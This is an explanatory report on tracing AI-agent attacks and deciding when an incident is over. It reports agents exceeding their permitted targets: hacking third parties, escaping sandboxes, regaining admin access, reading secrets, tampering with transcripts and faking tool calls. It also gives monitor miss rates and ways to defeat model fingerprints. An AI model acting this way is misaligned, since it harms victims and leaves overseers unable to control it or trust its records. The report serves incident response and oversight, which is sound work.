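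*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes fingerprinting a model by having it watermark only its answers to questions of a chosen kind. The researchers fine-tuned three such models on data picked to be especially likely to erase the fingerprint. They could still detect it every time, but detected the fingerprints of two older schemes at most 40% of the time.

These results mostly concern people who modify a model for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* found that an operator who sets out to hide the fingerprint could completely defeat all ten schemes it examined while keeping the models useful. Some newer designs may do better, but investigators shouldn't conclude anything from a missing fingerprint. The same goes for a missing watermark in a model's text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*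 (2026) warns that these watermarks can become undetectable after someone fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model.

A model's safety training can also serve as a fingerprint. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by internal patterns connected with refusing requests. These patterns survive most modifications but are vulnerable to attacks that break the safety training. This is a serious weakness for tracing incidents, because criminals often choose a model because someone has removed its refusals.

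### Rented computers, payments and downloads

An operator who has no account with an AI company may still have one with a computing provider, especially if the model is large. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 520 gigabytes and needs seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such hardware, so they would probably rent it. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

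A computing provider usually knows who pays for a machine, when it was running and which IP addresses connected to it, but not what the model wrote. With the right legal order, the provider may also be able to copy the machine's memory and disk, including the weights and any logs. Responders should ask for this copy before asking the provider to shut the machine down.

Investigators first have to find the provider. The addresses in a victim's logs may lead to a hijacked machine or a relay, while the model runs somewhere else. Payment records can lead to a stolen card.

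Download records are weaker evidence, because a popular model has a huge number of downloads and people pass on copies that no website records. But the records are worth checking if a lineage test points to an obscure variant that only 40 accounts have downloaded.

Investigators have long traced hackers through this kind of infrastructure without needing to identify a model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how the US Justice Department seized the domains behind two hacking platforms in August 2026. The platforms had been run by a contractor group whose employer's clients included China's security ministry. The group's scanning machines reported to central domains that the authorities could seize, but by the time of the seizure the group had been active for eight years.

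### What the name of the base model is worth

Suppose investigators establish that the fraudsters' agent runs on a variant of Qwen. Defenders then know roughly what it can do, such as which languages it handles well and how long it can keep an attack going without help. They also know what hardware it needs. They can test their defences against a copy of the model, and its developer may change the next release.

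The model's name is only a rough guide to its ability, since fine-tuning and a good harness can both make a model more dangerous. The name also gives responders almost no information about who the operator is, because anyone could have downloaded the same file. Identifying the model doesn't stop it from running, either.

An exact match between two seized copies can be more useful. If police in two countries find the same unpublished variant, the groups that held the copies probably share a supplier or are the same people.

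### How often attackers run their own models

No reliable figure exists for the share of incidents that involve privately run models. Most of the reports behind *AI Hacking Incidents* don't name the model, and a name such as DeepSeek doesn't show where the model was running. Biasini's log analysis can't provide a figure either, because it covered only attackers' use of cloud-based AI.

Criminals show plenty of interest in private models. *Dark AI*, a report by the security company BI.ZONE, found that uncensored models accounted for 22% of the criminal forum posts it studied, and that about 70% of the models on offer were modified open-source ones. This measures what criminals discuss, which may be quite different from what they use. Harnesses are easy to get too. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source ones for hacking.

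Lee argues that investigators are losing the ability to observe attacks as hackers move to Chinese models. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems, where they compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, couldn't determine which model the agents used. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

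Neither case shows that the attackers ran a model privately. Some of them may have used DeepSeek's own service, in which case DeepSeek has the records but may not share them with Taiwan. Better forensic tools won't solve that diplomatic problem.

The main reply to Lee is that attackers still want the strongest models, which are hosted. Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, cites a February 2026 Google report that found attackers often struggle to build capable models of their own and depend on mature hosted ones. The company expects criminals to use both. Some attackers steal other people's access to hosted models, as several cases in the ledger show. The difference in ability was still large in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British-American study that month gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of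 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

But much of the evidence for this preference comes from hosts and exposed servers, so that evidence, like the ledger, misses people who run a model privately.

Many attacks also don't need the strongest model. A Lawfare article discusses an unskilled attacker who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that Qwen 3.6 on a private machine would now do as well. Open-weight models are also getting closer to the best models at hacking. In 2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. If the smaller gap holds, attackers will be able to run the equivalent of today's best hosted models privately by the middle of 2027.

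Hosts will probably keep seeing many of the most ambitious attacks, at least for the first few months after each new model appears. They will likely stop seeing ordinary fraud sooner, because pretending to be a grandson in trouble doesn't take a frontier model. If every host searches its records in a fraud case and finds nothing, the police should focus on the phone lines and the bank accounts that received the money.

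## How can responders tell whether the threat continues?

Suppose the calls from fake grandchildren stop on Tuesday evening. The host may have suspended the right account, but the fraudsters may instead have switched to another model or run out of phone numbers. To find out whether the threat is over, the duty officer has to answer five questions, and a response can settle one while leaving the others open.

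| Question | Who can answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the sessions still running? | The host, or whoever controls the machines | Live sessions and scheduled jobs, compared with the incident's transcripts |
| Do stolen credentials or planted files still work? | The victim and every other organisation whose credentials the agents held | Proof that the old credentials fail; systems rebuilt from clean copies |
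| Do copies or related versions of the model run elsewhere? | The developer, if it has never released the weights; otherwise nobody | A list of all saved versions, compared with what is actually running |
| Would the same model do it again? | The developer, or an evaluator with access to the model | Reruns of the incident |
| Could another developer's model do the same? | Other developers and AI security institutes | The same tests on other models; searches of their own records |

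A victim can protect itself before it knows who attacked it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already closed the agents' way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The agents had lost their access on 13 July, a week before anyone knew that they were OpenAI's. But Hugging Face could not tell whether agents were still active outside its own systems, and on 19 July agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research network.

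### OpenAI's containment after 20 July

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July, and by the next day it had blocked new ones. Ending the sessions didn't remove everything the agents had set up, and a list of active agents might not have shown any of what remained. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had left automatic triggers that sent information to the others after the agent that set them up had stopped running. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.

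Leftover access was a more serious problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting the old accounts wouldn't have kept them out, because they could create new ones. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra, then its next model, but had gone through different post-training, the later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

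The same day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting suspicious files one at a time, but it doesn't depend on responders finding every one.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four other platforms, so OpenAI needed those platforms or their customers to revoke the stolen credentials.

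It took OpenAI longer to find every version of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family. The checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why the earlier search missed it. If an official had asked on 24 July whether the whole family was off, staff would probably have said yes in good faith and been wrong.

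Shutting down a model family may also leave models distilled from it running. Wijk and colleagues' review didn't cover whether the research model had produced training data for other models.

OpenAI made the research model unavailable even to its own researchers. That prevents another attack for as long as the weights stay locked, but it also means nobody can test what the model would do. Wijk and colleagues, who estimate that this model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, could not query it.

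GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the others, is a public model, so OpenAI needed evidence that customers' agents wouldn't do the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure it is supposed to leave alone. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. The result also doesn't cover business customers who connect the model to their own harness, although OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests may still stop their agents.

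OpenAI couldn't say whether another company's model would do the same. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's announcement helped to answer that question by prompting the search that uncovered Claude's break-ins. OpenAI also reported the flaws its agents had found to JFrog, which makes the package server's software, and helped check the fixes. Such fixes protect the software's other users against any model that tries to exploit the same flaws.

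### Rerunning an incident

An accident has no attacker to arrest, and the harm may recur whenever the same system encounters the same conditions. Historically, this has been the usual situation. Brennen presents an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Brennen recommends that every organisation have a standard procedure for reproducing incidents.

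Anthropic did this for its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. In one set of experiments, researchers cut a saved transcript just before a harmful step and tested how nine models carried on from there. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the malicious package to PyPI, held back in only about 23% of replays of its own session. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, held back every time. But when Opus 5 took over the session of an internal research model that had attacked a different target, it almost never held back. Replacing the old model with a newer one therefore wouldn't reliably have ended the threat.

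Replays can also show that an incident ended by luck. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But a model that continues once may be more likely to continue again, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

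A replay starts in the middle of a session that has already gone wrong, which may push the model to keep going, so Anthropic also built simulated scenarios that start from the beginning. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets on an imitation internet. An automated auditor runs the scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

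Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. The table compares it with other Claude models and includes two more scenarios. In one, the model gets coding work that it can't finish without testing the limits of its sandbox. The other is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
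| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating | Not given | Not given | 38% |

Anthropic made the simulated attack on Hugging Face technically easy, so the last column measures willingness to attack rather than skill. The result for the specially trained version suggests that a developer whose training rewards cheating has more reason to worry about a repeat.

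The ranking changes a lot between scenarios. Of the models in the table, Sonnet 4.6 did best in the hacking exercise and worst in the sandbox test, so a government that relied on one scenario could have cleared the wrong model. Small differences also mean little. Anthropic reports the hacking results out of 150 runs, too few to separate Opus 5 from Mythos 5.1.

### What a rerun cannot show

In every run of the hacking exercise that involved severe harm, the model had treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. It was right, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model may behave worse in a simulation than on the real internet if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, or better if it recognises a safety test. Mythos 5's 82% is still a serious warning, because the model also described its surroundings as simulated during the real incident, when they weren't. But the figure isn't an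 estimate of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use.

Evidence about Mythos 5 also comes from outside Anthropic's simulations. In August, AISI reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests. AISI had given it internet access on purpose, so the behaviour didn't depend on the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's incidents.

A rerun can also test the wrong system. The host may have updated the model since the incident, and the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's experiments suggests that the harness and standing instructions can greatly change a model's behavior even when the weights are the same. Investigators therefore need the exact model version, harness and settings from the incident. Developers should keep a copy that approved investigators can run in isolation, but investigators can't run OpenAI's locked model this way.

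Rare behaviour is the hardest to rule out. If a model causes harm in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so investigators need about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's first three incidents involved about one test run in 23,500, so investigators repeating the original testing exactly would need around 70,000 runs to have that chance. The runs in which Claude caused harm each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

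Researchers save time by recreating the conditions that seem to set off the behaviour. They learn what the model does under those conditions, but not how often they arise. Anthropic says it doesn't know how common those conditions are in ordinary use.

Developers can also try to remove the conditions that led to the behavior, and impossible tasks seem to be an important one. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. In replays of the internal research model's session, Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the model to abandon a broken task without penalty. From the point where its target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time.

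Reminding the model of the rules is a weaker remedy. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it to stay within the permitted targets just before its next step, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### Whether to stop an agent or watch it

Stopping an agent protects its victims, but it may also end the best chance to learn how far the attack has spread. While the agent is active, responders can see which machines it reaches and which credentials it tries, and they can plant canaries. If they close one entry point before finding the others, a hostile operator may notice and return through another.

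Watching intruders is more dangerous when they are AI agents than when they are human. At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recorded an average of about 160 agent actions every half hour.

OpenAI let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June. The agents spent the next week strengthening their control over the package server, and OpenAI learned little from the extra time.

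OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has a stricter rule for its tests. A monitor that detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Rules like these make sense for a developer's own agents, because the developer already has the transcript and loses only a test run by stopping the agent. The case for watching is stronger when a hostile customer may have several accounts, because suspending one could warn the customer before the host has found the rest. Even then, the host can ban accounts as it finds them, as Anthropic did while it was still mapping the espionage campaign of September 2025.

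Responders can sometimes learn much of what they would from watching a live attack, without the danger. They can disconnect the agent's machine from the network but leave it switched on, copy its memory and see what the agent tries to reach. They should let a live attack continue only if they can stop it within minutes, the likely damage is small and they can't get the same information from the logs.

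Listening to scam calls from fake grandchildren for another hour might reveal the bank accounts that receive the money, but a pensioner could lose their savings in that time. Police officers should answer the calls themselves, as in the canary protocol, so that the fraudsters' agent keeps talking but can't steal from anyone.

### Why a quiet period is weak evidence

OpenAI's repairs to the package server in early July seemed to work, because three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed. But agents got online again just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the hacking tests resuming. The lack of successful attempts before then was weak evidence that the repairs had worked, because the tests that had caused the trouble weren't running.

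The repairs also couldn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. On 8 July, agents running on that model found a new way to pass messages through the repaired server.

There was also a misleading lull in the attack on Hugging Face. The number of recorded actions fell by about half between 11 and 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended at the same time early on the 12th, but couldn't establish why. Early on the 13th, agents copied private source code. The attack appears to have ended that afternoon, but later actions may be missing because the account that Schneier quotes covers only those that Hugging Face was able to recover.

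A simple calculation shows how much a quiet period is worth. Suppose that on Friday the duty officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the fraudsters are still active, and nobody reports a call over the weekend. If an active gang would produce a weekend without reports one time in three, because fraudsters take days off and victims report late, the chance that they are still active is now:

(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 25%

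The officer can be more optimistic than on Friday, but a one-in-four chance is far too high for an all-clear. A quiet weekend would be better evidence if banks were watching for the payments, because the officer would depend less on victims' reports. In harder cases, victims may not know that anything has happened, as with the organisations that Claude broke into.

### When an all-clear is justified

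An all-clear should state exactly what it covers. Hugging Face could have given one for its own systems once it had closed the way in, rebuilt its machines and replaced the credentials, even though the agents' origin was still unknown. OpenAI couldn't have given one for the research model's family before 29 July. A government should declare the whole incident over only when:

- The host or operator has ended every session connected with the incident, blocked new ones and removed any programs, accounts and messages that the agents left behind.
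- Every organisation whose credentials the agents held has replaced them and checked that the old ones no longer work. Each has also rebuilt its compromised machines from clean copies.
- The developer has listed every copy and descendant of the model, and someone who didn't carry out the shutdown has compared the list with what is running.
- The model stays off, or the developer has rerun the incident with the original harness and fixed what caused the behaviour.
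- Other developers have received the indicators of compromise and searched their own records, and the makers of any vulnerable software have released fixes.
- Responders have kept watching after normal activity resumed, using monitors that can detect the original incident.

Developers should test those monitors on the old transcripts. The Anthropic monitor that missed the PyPI incident flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

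The developer should also restart its work in stages. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests and most of the training it had paused, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review.

If the attackers used an open-weight model, nobody can list all the copies, so officials can only declare that a particular operation has ended. Before doing so, they would need to know that police are holding the machines and the people who ran them, and that the stolen credentials no longer work. Until then, the duty officer can tell the banks that the host has suspended an account and that the calls have stopped, and ask them to keep their extra checks on large transfers by pensioners.

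## How certain can an attribution be, and what does a mistake cost?

The duty officer may have to call a developer, suspend an account or brief a minister before anyone can prove who was responsible. The officer therefore needs to know how strong the evidence is and how strong it must be to justify each action.

### Combining evidence

Suppose 20 models could be behind the calls from fake grandchildren, and the officer has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 5%. A laboratory then matches the transcripts to the fingerprint of one of them, Model A. Its test reports a match for the right model 90% of the time and for a wrong one 2% of the time.

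Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if Model A is responsible than if it isn't. Here it is 90/2 = 45. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the match multiplies these by 45, giving odds of 45 to 19, or a probability of about 70%. That is lower than 90% because the other 19 models together had a fair chance of producing a false match.

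Police then find a server that the fraudsters used to place the calls, and it contains an access key for Model A's host. Suppose police would find such a key in 90% of cases if Model A were responsible and in 0.09% if it weren't. The key is then a thousand times more likely to turn up if Model A is responsible, so the odds that it is rise to 45,000 to 19, a probability of more than 99.9%.

### Clues that share a cause

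Multiplying like this works only if the clues are independent, meaning that once you know whether Model A is responsible, seeing one clue doesn't change the probability of seeing the other. The access key and the writing style probably meet this condition, unless somebody planted both.

A second fingerprint test on the same transcripts is probably not independent of the first, because both may be reacting to the same misleading feature, such as a script that the fraudsters copied. If the second test is as accurate as the first and the officer multiplies the odds by 45 again, the probability appears to rise from 70% to 99%. But if the second test always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 70%. If it confirms 95% of the correct matches and half of the false ones, the probability rises only to about 82%.

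Responders can avoid overcounting evidence by asking whether one mistake, or one liar, could have produced two clues. For example, a single hacker who had broken into OpenAI could have left all the traces that connected the company with the Hugging Face intrusion. Until OpenAI's transcripts ruled that hacker out, treating the traces as separate thousand-to-one clues would have overstated the case.

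### When the true source is not on the list

The calculation also assumed that one of the 20 models was responsible. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the source is an unlisted model, and that this model writes so much like Model A that the test would attribute its text to Model A 90% of the time. Ko and colleagues found resemblances about as strong as this between models from different developers.

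| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of a match with Model A | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 90% | 30% |
| One of the other 19 models | 85% | 2% | 11% |
| A model nobody listed | 10% | 90% | 59% |

The same match now makes Model A only 30% likely, and an unlisted model is the best explanation.

A list of suspects should always leave some probability for "something else". On 16 July, Hugging Face suggested that its intruder was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. An analyst who divided all the probability between those two would have given zero probability to a developer's own test. No evidence could then have corrected the error, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

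### A forged fingerprint at the Olympics

Researchers usually measure a test's error rate on ordinary material, so the rate doesn't account for deliberate attempts to fool the test. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disabled computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and took down the Games' website and public Wi-Fi. Within days, researchers had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

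The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called the Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Kaspersky found this header in no other file in its database, so by that measure the rate of false matches was zero.

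According to Kaspersky, this and other similarities led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. But *The devil’s in the Rich header*, published on the company's research blog, Securelist, says the match seemed too good to be true from the beginning, so the researchers held back from naming anyone.

The researchers exposed the forgery by comparing the record with the program. The record indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, but the program contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus malware. The researchers also found another version of the wiper with what looked like a genuine record. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built this version less than two hours after the attack, and they may have forgotten the disguise in their hurry. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware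 a false flag operation* (2018) also notes that the North Korean attacks had used passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

Britain and the United States officially blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

In the example of Model A, the possibility of forgery makes the attribution much less certain, because one person can plant both clues. Suppose Model A is responsible in 5,000 of 100,000 similar cases, and both the fingerprint and the access key turn up in 4,050 of those 5,000. In the other 95,000 cases, both clues turn up by chance only about twice. If a forger plants both in 1% of those 95,000 cases, that adds 950 false leads, and the probability that Model A is responsible when both clues turn up falls from over 99.9% to 81%.

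Framing another company may be easier with AI than it was with Olympic Destroyer. An attacker who wants to frame a Chinese developer could run the developer's actual model instead of imitating it, because many Chinese models are free to download. The fingerprint would then be genuine, and investigators would be mistaken only if they blamed the developer, or China, for the attack.

### Genuine evidence that misleads

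An operation may involve more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI, an internal prototype primarily drove the incident. A perfect fingerprint test on the commands from GPT-5.6 Sol's agents would have correctly identified that model but missed the prototype. Investigators should test each session separately where they can, and allow for the possibility that more than one model was involved.

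Some hosts route requests between models, for example by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. A single conversation can contain answers from two models, even though the customer selected only one model name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list hidden routing as one reason a replay may not reproduce what happened. If the host kept its routing records, investigators can use them to identify which model gave each answer.

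A resold account may still be registered in the seller's name. If several buyers share it, investigators may blame one person for what several people did.

In attribution laundering, agents share an act so that none of them appears decisive. Sardianos and colleagues say investigators of such a case should report how far they searched and shouldn't treat the result as clearing anyone. The same pattern can also be innocent, because companies run interchangeable copies of an agent for reliability.

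Responders need to check even a host's transcripts. ChinaTalk, citing METR, reports that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and a few found a way to fake tool calls. A victim's logs are valuable partly because the agents' developer doesn't control them.

### How analysts state their confidence

American intelligence agencies follow a directive, ICD 203, that separates likelihood from confidence, which people often confuse. Likelihood is how probable a conclusion is, and the directive sets a probability range for each term, such as 55–80% for "likely". Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. According to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, analysts must not combine the two in one sentence.

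After the first fingerprint test, the officer might write, "Model A is likely to be the source. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a single test." A minister who read only the first sentence might not realise that one more piece of evidence could overturn the estimate.

Security companies use similar scales. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally requires consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps or assumptions and little potential for deception. Low confidence generally means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability. Sophos warns that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. TrendAI scores each piece of evidence so that the confidence level doesn't depend on one analyst's opinion.

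Analysts can also decline to name anyone. Recorded Future was right to do so five days after the Olympic attack, given the evidence available. Its *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported that similarities in the code had produced many leads but "no conclusive attribution", and that the mix of similarities might be a deliberate trick.

Governments are usually less open about their uncertainty. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung studied official public attributions and found that states only occasionally mentioned technical evidence and in just a few cases gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

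### What a court adds

An intelligence agency can rely on secret sources and expert judgement, but in a trial the other side can challenge the evidence, so investigators must be able to show how they obtained it, who has held it since and why their method works. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that people without technical training must be able to follow the reasoning, and that the report mustn't hide uncertainty. In their financial advice example, the firm's report grades each claim separately instead of grading the attribution as a whole.

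American courts may consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence based on it. A laboratory that has tested its fingerprint only on unaltered essays would struggle to give a meaningful rate for a fraudster's phone calls. Sardianos and colleagues point out that defendants often can't inspect the proprietary systems that produced the evidence against them. This could be a serious problem if only the developer can run the model.

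A civil claimant generally has to show that their claim is more likely than not true, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor also has to prove that a particular person is guilty, and each further step in an attribution lowers confidence in the result. If investigators are 95% sure of the model, 80% sure who operated it given that model, and 70% sure that this person was working for a government, they are 53% sure of all three (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7).

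### How much certainty each action needs

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) argues that the kind of attribution a decision-maker needs depends on the goal. For example, the officer needs to identify only the account to stop the phone calls.

The probability needed also depends on the consequences. If acting correctly prevents a loss of B and acting wrongly causes a loss of C, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is greater than C / (B + C). Suppose failing to reach the right developer would do 99 times as much harm as a wasted phone call. The threshold is then 1%, so the officer should call the developers of all 20 models before doing any tests. If a false public accusation would do 19 times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the threshold is 95%.

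Nobody can measure these losses precisely, and some actions have legal thresholds as well. The table gives a rough guide.

| Action | What should suffice | What happens if it's a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a developer or host to search and save its records | A plausible lead | Staff lose a few hours |
| Suspending an account temporarily | Probable involvement, preferably from the host's own records | A customer loses service until the host restores it |
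| Obtaining conversations with a warrant | Probable cause, in the United States | Police read an innocent person's conversations |
| Publicly naming a company or government | High confidence from independent sources, with deception considered | Lasting damage to reputations and relations |
| Retaliating against a state in ways that would otherwise be unlawful | Clear and convincing evidence, and a correct answer | The retaliating state breaks international law |

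With the risk of forgery included, the 81% case against Model A would justify suspending the account behind the access key for a day while the host checked its transcripts, but it wouldn't justify announcing the attribution publicly.

### Bystanders in the Hugging Face case

A public account can correctly identify the main culprit and still mislead people about who else was responsible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked a hacking test to the machine at Modal that OpenAI's agents had used as a base. The machine carried the name of CyberGym, which the Berkeley researchers behind ExploitGym had also made, so readers could easily assume that those researchers had left the machine open. One of them, Jingxuan He, said that many copies of CyberGym existed and he didn't know who had set this one up, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026).

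Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July, three days after publishing it. Dubach summarises the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face now said that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in running OpenAI's test, and that an unknown third party had set up the software on the machine and labelled it CyberGym. That software had an opening that the original CyberGym doesn't have. Hugging Face also withdrew its stronger wording about answer keys and said only that the stolen datasets appeared to be connected with the tests.

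The label was weak evidence because anyone can name a program CyberGym. Dubach recommends marking each claim in an incident report as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. If the machine's owner had been marked "unknown" from the start, fewer readers might have suspected the researchers.

### If the model had been Chinese

On 3 August, Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis", he wrote. He is probably right, even though the same test could have gone wrong in the same way, with no person telling the agents to attack. OpenAI could support its explanation by letting American reviewers read the transcripts. A Chinese developer with the same kind of evidence might have found few people in Washington willing to trust it.

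National rivalry affected how people interpreted even the correct attribution. ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese commentators quickly presented the incident as a case of dangerous American AI getting out of control, while others focused more cautiously on what Chinese organisations should do.

The phrase "a Chinese model" could also have misled investigators. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack, so if an outsider had found traces of a Chinese model on Hugging Face's servers, they might have come from that analysis.

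In *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kastelic describes the similar error of assuming that a state is responsible because an attack came from its territory. Hasty or biased political decisions can also lead to misattribution before investigators have finished. The accused state may respond with more than a denial, and the dispute can then escalate. Axios warned in 2018 that wrongly blaming North Korea for the Olympic attack could have led to sanctions or war.

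An honest mistake about who carried out an attack is no defence in international law. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, one state attacks another's power grid and frames a third, and the victim retaliates by causing power cuts across the innocent country. The victim is legally responsible for that retaliation, while the state that framed the innocent country is responsible for the original attack but not for the retaliation. CCDCOE explains that a state can correctly apply the accepted standard of reasonableness and still commit a wrongful act if it identifies the wrong culprit.

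Too much caution is also risky, since agents may still be doing damage elsewhere, as they were at OpenAI on 19 July. Kastelic also warns that a lack of accountability may encourage states to develop more offensive capabilities.

Governments can act on what they know without guessing at the rest. After the July attack on Taiwanese government systems, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but didn't name a source, according to Lee. Other agencies could start looking for similar activity before anyone had identified the source.

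Kastelic advises governments to talk to the states involved first, and to react internationally only if that fails. In Schneier's scenario, American officials could have started by privately asking the Chinese developer to search its transcripts for the stolen credentials. If the developer had produced records that matched Hugging Face's logs, both governments would have had evidence of an accident before either made an accusation. The officials would have learned much less from a refusal, since an innocent company might also refuse to open its records to a foreign government.

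## What forensic capacity do governments have, and what do they lack?

An official who asks a developer to search its transcripts needs to know whom to call and to have colleagues who can check the answer. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all employ people who evaluate AI models and people who investigate computer break-ins. But the two groups mostly work for different organisations, and by the end of 2026 none of the three governments had announced a standing team that combines both skills to trace AI incidents.

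### The United States

The American government tests AI models at a small centre inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In 2026 the administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide for people considering government jobs, the centre has voluntary agreements with leading developers and evaluates what their models can do in areas such as hacking and biology. The guide mentions no role for the centre in live incidents.

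ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for 40 people.

The centre has no permanent director either. The administration hired one in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the resignation on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

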